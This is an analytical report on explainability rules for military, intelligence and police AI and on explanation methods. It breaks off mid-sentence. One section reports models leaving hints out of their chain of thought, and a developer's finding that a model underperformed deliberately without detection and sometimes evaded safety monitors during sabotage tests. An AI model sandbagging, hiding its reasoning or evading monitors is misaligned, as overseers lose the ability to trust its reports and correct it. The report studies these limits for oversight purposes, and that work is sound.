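The Department of Defense added the word "explainable" to its directive on autonomous weapons in a January 2023 revision. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers to use appropriate technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS, who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, marked the clause as new in his annotated copy, though he found much of the rest familiar (Scharre, 2023).

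The clause requires the technology to be explainable *by* relevant personnel, not to them. An engineer who can explain well how the detector works would apparently satisfy it, even if the operator sees only a box and a score. What counts as appropriate also varies with the likely consequences of an unintended attack, so programme managers have considerable room to decide how much explanation a weapon needs.

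The directive is more specific about operators. Their screens must show clearly which actions they must perform and which the system will perform, and commanders must learn the system's capabilities and limitations under realistic conditions. This is close to the modest understanding that Wood considers sufficient. The reliability requirements are stricter still. A weapon must work in tests against adaptive adversaries using realistic countermeasures. It must also finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or stop or request the operator's input. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and a substantial change to the algorithms or the expected countermeasures requires repeating the approvals.

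The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may be able to exercise that judgement by choosing where and when to release a weapon. The directive does not require a human to approve every strike, though people often read it that way. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system, so Maven's nominations and the agents on the army's networks seem to fall outside its clause on explanation.

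The defense secretary's AI strategy of January 2026 put the department on a wartime footing, called for an "AI first" force and set new timelines for development, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The strategy also expanded the meaning of "Responsible AI", the department's name for putting the 2020 principles into practice. The department must now use models whose suppliers impose no usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and its buyers must treat a model's "objectivity" as a primary criterion. A model could meet both conditions without showing an operator why it recommended a target.

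In April the military revised its doctrine on joint targeting, which sets out how American forces decide what to attack. The document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg's reporters saw it, and *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a new chapter on the future, which envisages a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both accounts could be correct, since the chapter is about possible future systems and the official was describing current practice.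 But a person monitoring actions that software has begun needs to recognise a bad one quickly, and the published excerpts don't describe what information that person would have.

The most important of these documents is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It requires AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones the system was not intended for. Steerability is defined as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards a given set of objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor and correct its operation and outcomes.

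The public text does not require anyone to be able to explain an output. An opaque detector with an excellent test record, an off switch and engineers who could retrain it might well satisfy all four definitions. Controllability implies some record-keeping, because nobody can monitor outcomes without recording them. Engineers could also steer a system's internal behaviour more easily if they could see its internal workings. These are practical reasons for wanting explanations, but an agency that could monitor and steer its systems without them would still comply.

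NSPM-11 also replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject and provided for a classified annex, which may contain requirements that are not in the public text. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for the lawful use of AI. NSPM-11 expressly gives no one the right to enforce it in court.

It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 version as the latest. News reports up to late November do not appear to mention a new one, though the department could have issued it without publicity, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 clause on explanation stands until a replacement takes effect. The replacement ought to settle what the directive covers. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*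 that the existing definitions need updating because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

### Putting the American rules into practice

GAO's report shows how much work it takes to turn principles into changes in routine practice. In 2022 the department divided its principles into 64 lines of effort and left most of the execution to the individual services and agencies. By February 2026 these had reported 378 uses of AI. The chief digital and AI officer is supposed to guide their work, but GAO found that his office had problems with collaboration and staffing. GAO recommended that the department define the roles and responsibilities of the members of its forum for resolving questions about responsible AI, and decide how often they should meet. It also recommended action on the shortage of suitable staff, and suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry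 out GAO's earlier recommendations on similar matters.

This matters especially for the 2023 clause, because the words "explainable by relevant personnel" have little effect if a service has no personnel who can do the explaining.

Procurement rules may have more influence than principles, because a supplier who ignores the rules can lose a contract. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports on a memo of 20 October that gives buyers standard wording for language model contracts. The memo implements a presidential order against "woke AI" and mostly concerns political neutrality. But the order also requires models to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and suppliers have to document how they comply. For an analyst reading a machine's summary of conflicting reports, the uncertainty requirement could be more useful than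 anything in the 2020 principles. It would still be hard to enforce, since a model can produce cautious phrases without getting any better at identifying which of its answers are doubtful.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September, requiring teams that use AI to write or test software to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved. Human reviewers must also approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for safety or security. The record would help an investigator trace the source of a fault in the code, but it does not cover what the software later recommended to a commander.

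### Britain, NATO and the Red Cross

Understanding is one of the five principles in the UK Ministry of Defence's internal directive, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Relevant people must appropriately understand both AI systems "and their outputs", and designers must build in mechanisms that make this possible. This is an important difference from the American clause, which mentions technologies and data sources but not outputs. JSP 936 also expressly covers tools that develop courses of action, allocate tasks or plan logistics, so a British version of Maven would be within its scope.

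Three of its more practical provisions are relevant to the case of the operator and the lorry. Anything produced with AI must be labelled as such. Where a system advises an operator, the people responsible should identify alternative sources of the same information and their provenance (where the information came from and who has handled it). This is meant to show how much the AI influences the operator's decision. If her only other source on the lorry is a report from the same drone feed, she has no real alternative. For components that carry major risk or above, officials should record why they chose AI over an existing technology, given that AI can be opaque and unpredictable.

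The directive's provisions on alternative sources and recorded reasons use "should", which is weaker than "must". The directive also lets projects adapt requirements they cannot meet, provided they assess and manage the additional risk. The phrase "appropriately understood" is also open to argument, because a handler of the kind Wood wants could claim to understand a system's outputs without being able to explain any of them.

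NATO's members adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. One of them, "Explainability and Traceability", commits members to AI that is "appropriately understandable and transparent", with the help of review methods, sources and procedures. It also mentions verification and validation at national or NATO level. The principles are political commitments, and no NATO body can penalise a member for fielding an opaque system. They give officials a shared vocabulary and perhaps a principle to cite in discussions.

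The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) comes closer to making explanation a condition of legality. In 2021 it called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This proposal requires people to be able to explain the weapon's *effects*. The anti-radiation missile would arguably meet that requirement, because its users can predict what it will fly towards. A drone that attacked whatever a large neural network scored highly would be much less likely to meet it. The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict all others by type of target, duration, area and situation, with humans able to supervise and intervene. As guardian of the Geneva Conventions, the ICRC has great authority on the law of war, but its positions are not legally binding.

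### The November 2026 weapons talks

States have discussed such a treaty for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention's seventh review conference ran in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until early on Saturday 21 November. A group of government experts had already agreed on the elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding.

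Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts have two more years to develop an instrument and will recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before.

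Much of the dispute was over the word "negotiate", which some delegations refused to accept, so the mandate is to "elaborate" an instrument. According to *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a Banner and Backbone newsletter item that compiles press reports, the United States had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding text. The Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, reported that a majority of countries favoured binding rules, while the United States and Russia opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so either country can block a protocol in 2028.

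The talks are about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention in those steps. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. This definition excludes a system that nominates a target for a commander to approve, however quickly the commander does so.

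### Intelligence, police and borders

Intelligence analysts have had to give reasons since long before language models existed. Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in its present form in 2015, sets standards for American intelligence agencies' written assessments. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. The directive also assigns probability ranges to terms such as "very likely" (80 to 95 per cent) and "very unlikely" (5 to 20 per cent).

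The directive makes no exception for assessments that a machine helped to write, so an analyst who pastes in a model's summary is answerable for its sources. In the lorry example, an analyst who treated the detector's 92 per cent as the probability that the vehicle was a missile launcher would report that this was "very likely". Given how few launchers there are on those roads, the correct phrase would be "very unlikely". The directive requires the analyst to state a probability that others can check and to explain its basis, but it sets no such requirement for the detector's output. An analyst who cannot find out how the software reached its figure can comply by describing the software as a source of uncertain quality.

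The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the clearest legal right to an explanation, but it does not apply to AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a police force later uses the same system for ordinary law enforcement, the exemption does not cover that use.

Police and border agencies have extensive duties by comparison. The Act classes as high-risk many systems that identify people, evaluate evidence or assess the risk that a traveller poses. Suppliers must design these systems to keep automatic logs, so that their operation can be traced, and make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The systems must also meet standards of accuracy and robustness. People must oversee them and be aware of automation bias. For remote face recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone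 acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border agencies. A person significantly affected by a decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, subject to exceptions in other laws.

Most of this is not yet in force. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The right to an explanation depends on the high-risk classification, so the delay presumably weakens that right. Under the Act as adopted, AI components of the EU's large shared border databases have until the end of 2030 to comply. Some prohibitions already apply. Since February 2025, police have not been allowed to use AI to predict, solely from a personality profile, that a particular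 person will commit a crime.

In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security bars its officers from relying solely on AI output for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or denials of benefits. The rule requires human judgement, but an officer who has other grounds can follow it without knowing why the software picked someone out. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a revised version allows the department's chief AI officer to waive any requirement, including the prohibitions, if other law permits it and he documents the reasons. Travellers in Europe will eventually be able to cite a statute, whereas those in the United States have a directive that one official can set aside, along with the protections of the constitution and other laws.

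### Almost nothing on world models

The third thing people want from military AI is the ability to predict how a situation will change. These texts require very little of it, even though the law of armed conflict constantly requires commanders to predict the civilian harm an attack will cause and the advantage it will bring. If software supplies these predictions, the quality of the commander's judgement depends largely on how good they are, but no rule described above sets a standard for them.

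The closest wording to a requirement that AI understand the world correctly is a definition in JSP 936. Taken from NATO, it defines autonomy as choosing between courses of action on the basis of knowledge and "a contextual understanding of the world, itself, and the situation". This describes what an autonomous system does, but doesn't require anyone to check that its understanding is correct. JSP 936 also refers developers to a separate British rulebook for models and simulations, which may apply when AI takes the form of a model. Directive 3000.09 requires tests against an adversary who adapts. Those tests would show whether a weapon keeps working when the enemy changes behaviour, but the weapon could pass without predicting what the enemy does. The directive wouldn't require even that test for a planning tool that forecasts the enemy's reply to each option, because such a tool isn't a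 weapon system.

### Speed or stricter duties

Supporters of moving faster argue that delay also kills people. Hegseth made this argument explicitly in a memo of 28 September 2026 on defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that legal reviews of these defences should take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the information they need, and that commanders must weigh the risk of waiting as well as the risk of using the system. An official who rejects a request has to sign an explanation. If a drone kills soldiers at a base while a working defence is awaiting approval, the officials who ran the approval process bear some responsibility. NSPM-11 adds that rivals are deploying military AI with little regard for human oversight, and that previous administrations slowed adoption with undue bureaucracy. American diplomats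 have long maintained at the UN that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons.

Those who want stricter duties reply that officials who can rewrite the rules will do so when the rules become inconvenient. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, calls for binding prohibitions and controls before autonomous weapons become entrenched in military practice. The groups fear unlawful killings and a loss of accountability for them. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) makes a similar complaint about NSPM-11, accusing it of paying lip service to constitutional rights. Admiral Frank Bradley, who commands American special operations forces, is also cautious. He expects that AI may one day determine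 what to hit, but told a conference that people must first have confidence that it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

Hegseth's argument is convincing for the systems his memo covers, because mistakes in defences against drones, as in those against missiles, soon become apparent. It is much less convincing for software that nominates buildings or people as targets, because faster approval does not make anyone in the building safer. Events of the past few years also support the critics' point about durability. In the United States, a new president replaced his predecessor's memorandum, and a department that had prohibited certain uses of AI gave one of its own officials the power to permit them.

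The two sides conflict less over explanation than over human approval. A duty to explain each target before a strike would take time that may not be available, but a duty to find out before deployment what a detector responds to would take a tester some days or weeks and would not slow any attack. The 2023 directive already goes some way towards such a duty for weapons. Extending the directive to decision-support systems would probably do more for the lorry driver than a protocol in 2028, because the Geneva talks do not cover the software that flagged him.

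## Whether an explanation reports what the system computed

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what the system computed, and plausible to the degree that it sounds right to its reader. It can have either quality without the other. In the lorry case, the operator would find "long cylinder on the back" plausible and "trees close by" odd, but the second may be the faithful explanation.

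She can judge plausibility by reading the explanation. To judge faithfulness, someone has to compare the explanation with the system's true reasons, and nobody has a list of those for a large neural network. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by changing whatever the explanation identifies as important, running the system again and checking whether the output changes as it should. Many papers leave this test out. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) cites a review of about 200 publications on explaining AI for satellite and aerial images. Only 16 measured the quality of the explanations, and the vast majority relied on people's judgement, which mostly tests plausibility.

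### Models simple enough to read

The surest way to get a faithful explanation is to use a model that a person can follow. Suppose a border agency scores freight with five rules, each of which adds a fixed number of points. An officer who wants to know why a container scored seven can add up the points herself. Her sum is a faithful explanation because it is the model's entire computation.

A short list of readable rules works well when the inputs are already facts, such as a port of origin or a declared weight. It works badly on raw pictures, because no short list of rules about pixel brightness will recognise a truck. An agency can feed a network's output into readable rules, but then the officer can read only the last step. If the rule is "add three points when the scanner detects hidden metal", she still doesn't know why the scanner detected it.

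Radar engineers have tried to make more of the process readable. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) describes a target recogniser that converts a network's internal features into scattering centres, points that reflect radar strongly, such as the corners of a vehicle. The recogniser multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results to get its prediction. The paper reports accurate recognition on four benchmark datasets. A tester could check whether a heavily weighted reflection comes from the launch tube, but would still have to trust the conversion into scattering centres, which is much harder to follow than the sum.

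### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map showing which parts of an image contributed to a model's output. It is a form of feature attribution, a group of methods that divide the output among the model's inputs.

The gradient method calculates, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Grad-CAM does something similar near the end of the network, where units respond to larger patterns such as wheels. It calculates how strongly each pattern affects the score on average over the whole picture, multiplies each pattern's map by that average, adds the maps and keeps only the positive part. Occlusion, the simplest method, covers one patch of the picture, runs the detector again, records how far the score falls, and moves on to the next patch.

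Some of these maps depend very little on the network they are supposed to explain. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change. The second shuffles the labels on the training pictures, so that a network can only memorise them, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

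Maps made with plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps after the researchers randomised the weights. These maps looked much like the output of an edge-detection program, which outlines shapes without any training. An operator who saw such an outline of the lorry would naturally think the detector had concentrated on the lorry.

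Inspecting the maps by eye was also misleading for Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients as a blank image gradually changes into the picture. Viewers could still see a bird in its map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, although the pattern of positive and negative contributions was already scrambled. Passing the tests shows only that a map depends on the network in some way, and the map may still misreport what the network did.

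Grad-CAM passed, but it works poorly when an image contains several objects, because its averaging merges their contributions. Klotz and colleagues cite an overhead scene with five aeroplanes in which it highlighted only one. An operator looking at a convoy could easily conclude from such a map that the detector had reacted to only one vehicle.

The result of occluding part of an image depends on what covers it. When Klotz and colleagues blacked out part of a field in an aerial photograph, the classifier's confidence that the image showed farmland rose from 0.90 to 0.99. Networks are unreliable on images unlike their training data, which rarely contains black rectangles. Blacking out a patch also sets its pixels to zero, a value that has no physical meaning in a thermal image.

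The usual scores for faithfulness have the same weakness, since they also delete the highlighted parts and measure how far the output falls. A poor score may mean that the map is wrong, or only that the network reacted strangely to the deletion. Klotz and colleagues found it more dependable to use randomisation tests or to test whether a map stays stable when the picture changes slightly, but both measure something weaker than faithfulness. Some of these problems should be less severe for vehicles than for farmland and forest, which fill much of a picture. A program can delete half of a field and still leave evidence that it is a field.

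*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that even a faithful map helps people find where to look, but not what in that area drives the decision. A bright patch over the drainage pipe could mean that the detector responded to the pipe's length, its colour or the shadow beneath it.

### Surrogates and counterfactuals

A surrogate is a simple model fitted to the behaviour of a complicated one. LIME, a widely used method, builds a surrogate for a single picture. It divides the picture into patches, makes many copies with different patches blanked out, and runs the detector on each copy. It then finds the weighted sum of patches that best predicts the detector's scores, giving more influence to copies closer to the original. The weights are the explanation. For the lorry, they might show that the pipe adds 0.4 to the score and the trees add 0.3.

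LIME doesn't need access to the detector's internal weights, so an army could use it on a contractor's sealed product. But its figures describe the surrogate, which may match the detector on the copies and differ from it elsewhere. Sheh and Monteath point out that in general nobody can tell where or by how much it differs without further probing. Klotz and colleagues found that in overhead scenes, the surrogate has very little to learn from if the detector's answer stays the same until most of the picture has gone. It then gives every patch about the same importance. Testers can best use a surrogate to form hypotheses that they then check on the detector itself. If the surrogate assigns weight to the trees, for example, they can paint out the trees and run the detector on the altered picture.

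A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that produces a different output. For an image detector, a program can find one by altering the picture a little at a time, running the detector after each change, and keeping the smallest change that removes the label. The result answers "why this and not that?" It is also necessarily faithful in a narrow sense, because the detector did give those two outputs for those two pictures.

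People can draw the wrong conclusions from the pair. The distortion that made the network label a panda as a gibbon meets this definition of a counterfactual, but it doesn't show which features of a panda the network uses. If the program may make only realistic changes, someone has to decide what is realistic. Painting out trees leaves a smudge, and the detector may react to the smudge. Several changes might also each remove the flag, such as clearing the trees or shortening the pipe, and an operator who sees only one of them may think it is the only reason for the flag.

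### Shapley attribution, with a worked example

Shapley attribution comes from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture. Here the features are the partners and the score is what they have earned together. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the score when the model has only the features in S, so the right-hand bracket is the amount that i adds to the group. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The formula therefore adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages what i contributes.

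Suppose a simplified launcher detector uses only a vehicle's shape and location. It gives a score of 0.10 with neither feature, 0.50 with shape alone, 0.30 with location alone and 0.90 with both. The two features can be added in only two orders, shape first or location first.

| Order | Shape adds | Location adds |
|---|---|---|
| Shape first | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 |
| Location first | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
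| Average | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Shape receives 0.50 and location 0.30. Together they account for the whole rise of 0.80 from the starting score of 0.10 to the final score of 0.90.

None of this shows that 0.90 is the right score. The arithmetic would be the same if the vehicle were a lorry with a drainage pipe. The 0.30 for location might reflect a real tendency for crews in the region to hide launchers beside woods, or an accident in the choice of training pictures. Someone has to look at actual launchers and lorries to find out which.

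The figures also depend on what "shape alone" means. A network needs a complete picture, so the analyst has to fill in the missing location with, for example, backgrounds from other pictures, and a different filling would give different shares. Thirty patches can form more than a billion groups, which is too many to test, so practical software has to estimate the shares from a sample.

If the location gave the detector no information, the score would fall by 0.40, from 0.90 to 0.50, although a commander might reasonably read the 0.30 as the size of that fall. Other detectors could have the same shares and behave quite differently.

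| Score with | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Shape alone | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Location alone | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The formula gives 0.50 to shape and 0.30 to location in all three detectors. But without the location, detector B's confidence that it had found a launcher would still be fairly high, while detector C's would be very low.

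In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied attribution methods with two properties. The attributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and when a model is a sum of separate feature effects, each feature's attribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP, the usual software for Shapley attribution, and Integrated Gradients both have these properties. The paper proves that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, such attributions cannot guarantee better than random guessing about how the output would respond to a change in a feature. A positive attribution doesn't imply that increasing the feature would increase the score, and a zero attribution doesn't imply that the model ignores the feature.

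The theorem is about the worst case, so a tester may get better results with a particular detector. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend defining the question exactly, then running the model many times to answer it. For the lorry, that means giving the detector pictures with and without trees to see whether its output changes, which is what most people who ask about the trees want to know.

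A more recent preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), proves a limit on explanations that rank features by importance when some of those features tend to occur together. If almost every launcher in the training pictures stands beside trees, engineers who train two equally accurate detectors may end up with one that relies mainly on the launch tube and another that relies mainly on the trees. No single ranking that puts every feature in order can then be true of both detectors. Engineers can retrain a detector in a system like Maven overnight, and an explanation that was true of the old version may not be true of the new one.

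### Tests on radar images of vehicles

Some of the best evidence about military recognition comes from experiments that don't use an explanation method. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds pictures from radar echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested SAR recognisers on MSTAR, a public collection of images of ten military vehicles. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained networks on whole MSTAR pictures, on pictures showing only the vehicle, and on pictures with the vehicle blanked out. Shaya repeated this with ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types that also has a test on unfamiliar scenes.

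| Accuracy (per cent) | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 99.1 | 90.8 | 22.8 |
| Vehicle only | 98.5 | 87.3 | 30.8 |
| Background only | 73.3 | 63.3 | 6.9 |
| Guessing | 10 | 2.5 | about 2.5 |

Shaya trained a separate network for each kind of picture. The network that saw only a thin frame of ground around each military vehicle still named the vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time. That figure measures how well the background alone predicts the vehicle, and a network that sees the whole picture may use the background less. The results on new scenes are better evidence that such networks do use it. Networks trained on whole pictures did worse there than networks trained on vehicles alone, so the background had contributed to their errors.

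Shaya also tested SARATR-X, which its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images. It matched the other network's 99.1 per cent on whole MSTAR pictures, but still scored 79.2 per cent with the vehicle removed, so the earlier training had not stopped it from learning to use the background. The benchmark scores alone would not reveal that one network could get more out of the background than the other.

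Explanation methods can find this fault too. According to Shaya, a 2018 study applied Grad-CAM to an MSTAR network with 97.6 per cent accuracy and found that the network relied on the surroundings for six of the ten vehicles. A later study reached a similar conclusion with Shapley values. This is evidence in favour of both methods. But researchers had already demonstrated the fault in 2004 and 2005 without either method, and blanking out the vehicle takes only a little extra training and gives a figure that is easy to understand.

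These experiments cover recognisers that name a vehicle in a small picture. There is less published evidence on explaining military detectors that search whole scenes. *From transparency to trust* (2026), which outlines a doctoral project, says that the practical contribution of explainable AI still has limitations. The project will develop a way to show how much a detector relies on its infrared camera and how much on its ordinary one as conditions change. An operator could use this in fog, when one of the cameras may be nearly useless.

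### Why a chain of thought may leave out the cause

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. Its plain language and position before the answer make it appealing as an explanation. It can also affect the answer, since the model uses its own earlier text as input. But the model also uses the original prompt at every step, and most of the computation in its layers never becomes text, so the answer may depend on something that the chain doesn't mention. Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, which does little to encourage an accurate description of how the model reached them.

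Suppose an analyst gives a model a file on a walled compound and asks whether the compound is a command post. A covering note mentions that a colonel thinks it is. The model writes three paragraphs about antennas, guards and parked vehicles and concludes that the compound is a command post. Without the note, the model would have concluded that it wasn't. Even if everything in the three paragraphs is correct, the analyst would be wrong to treat the model's opinion as independent of the colonel's.

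In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested for this with hints. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes and repeats their design. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the hint has probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. In Young's version, one hint gives a Stanford professor's opinion. Others refer to an answer the model supposedly gave earlier, hide the answer in data attached to the question, or present the answer as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key.

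Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a long chain is not a sign that the model has disclosed the hint. When further training rewarded the models for exploiting hints, they used them more but mentioned them in less than 2 per cent of cases.

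Young tested twelve models whose weights anyone can download. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7 per cent of the time, ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often. The models acknowledged hints about an earlier answer least often (35.5 per cent), followed by the professor's opinion (53.9 per cent), while the rate for the stolen answer key was 79.4 per cent. For an analyst, the low rate for the professor's opinion matters more, because the colonel's opinion is much more like the professor's than like a stolen answer key.

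These percentages depend on the test as well as the model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test and 39 per cent in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, possible changes to the model, and a different standard for what counts as an acknowledgement. The percentages also depend heavily on the judge. Young's main judge, another language model, gave an overall rate of 69.7 per cent and a rate of 53.9 per cent for the professor's opinion. Keyword matching, with a panel of three models for the doubtful cases, gave 82.6 and 97.3 per cent. A chain can mention the professor without giving his opinion as the reason for the answer, and the two methods treat such cases differently. A buyer can compare two suppliers' disclosure rates only if the same people measured both in the same way.

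By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. In either case, a commander who receives only the answer will miss most of the information in the reasoning.

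Baker and colleagues, cited by Young, argue that an unfaithful chain of thought may still be highly informative for monitoring, even if it isn't a complete account of the computation. A chain that leaves out a colonel's opinion might still reveal that a model plans to delete a file. Monitoring is also easier on problems too hard for the model to solve without writing down the steps, because the text then has to contain part of the real computation.

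This advantage may be shrinking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released on 3 September, says that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

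Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. The company says that Astra generally respects security restrictions better than Sol, and reports that it received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The lower count is reassuring only if the flags don't depend on the chain of thought, because a model whose chain reveals less could receive fewer flags for that reason alone. OpenAI concludes that developers need to audit models by more than their chain of thought.

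Astra's design has caused a related worry. Fortune (2026) reports that it uses looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly, so that a model can do more of its work without writing anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune they were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps at all.

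### Looking inside a language model

Interpretability researchers try to examine the computation directly. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for following a single answer through the network. Researchers first train a more readable component, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the parts of the network that do much of the processing within each layer. According to Goodfire, a company that has replicated the method, the transcoder takes the input to one of these parts and predicts the outputs of the parts at that layer and all later ones. It makes these predictions using features, which are internal signals that researchers can often match to a recognisable idea such as "a city" or "a negative answer".

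The researchers then run a particular prompt. The imitation is imperfect, so they add back its error, the difference between its output and the real output, to keep the final answer the same. Next, they calculate how strongly each active feature, each piece of the prompt and each error directly affects the other features and the answer. They draw these effects as an attribution graph, a diagram of arrows leading from the prompt to the answer. To test the graph, they change a feature inside the model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. The software package *circuit-tracer* lets users run this test with a feature set to any value.

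Suppose an analyst asks a model which town has the headquarters of a brigade's parent corps. The graph might lead from the brigade to the corps and then to the town. If researchers replace the feature for that corps with the feature for another, and the model then outputs the other corps's town, they have good evidence that it used the corps as an intermediate step. A chain of thought could describe the same step without providing that evidence.

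The method's developers estimated that its graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are among the successes. The imitation can also get the right answer by a different route from the model's. In small artificial networks whose workings researchers already know, it sometimes turns a chain of several steps into a set of direct links. The graph for the brigade might then lead straight to the town, even though the model worked out the corps first. Interventions help to expose such errors, but only if someone thinks of the right one to try.

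In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, added a quicker way to see what a model is working with. Their Jacobian lens converts a model's internal state at a given layer into a ranked list of words. To build it, they measure how a small change in that state affects everything the model might write from that point on, and average the result over a thousand varied prompts. In simplified form,

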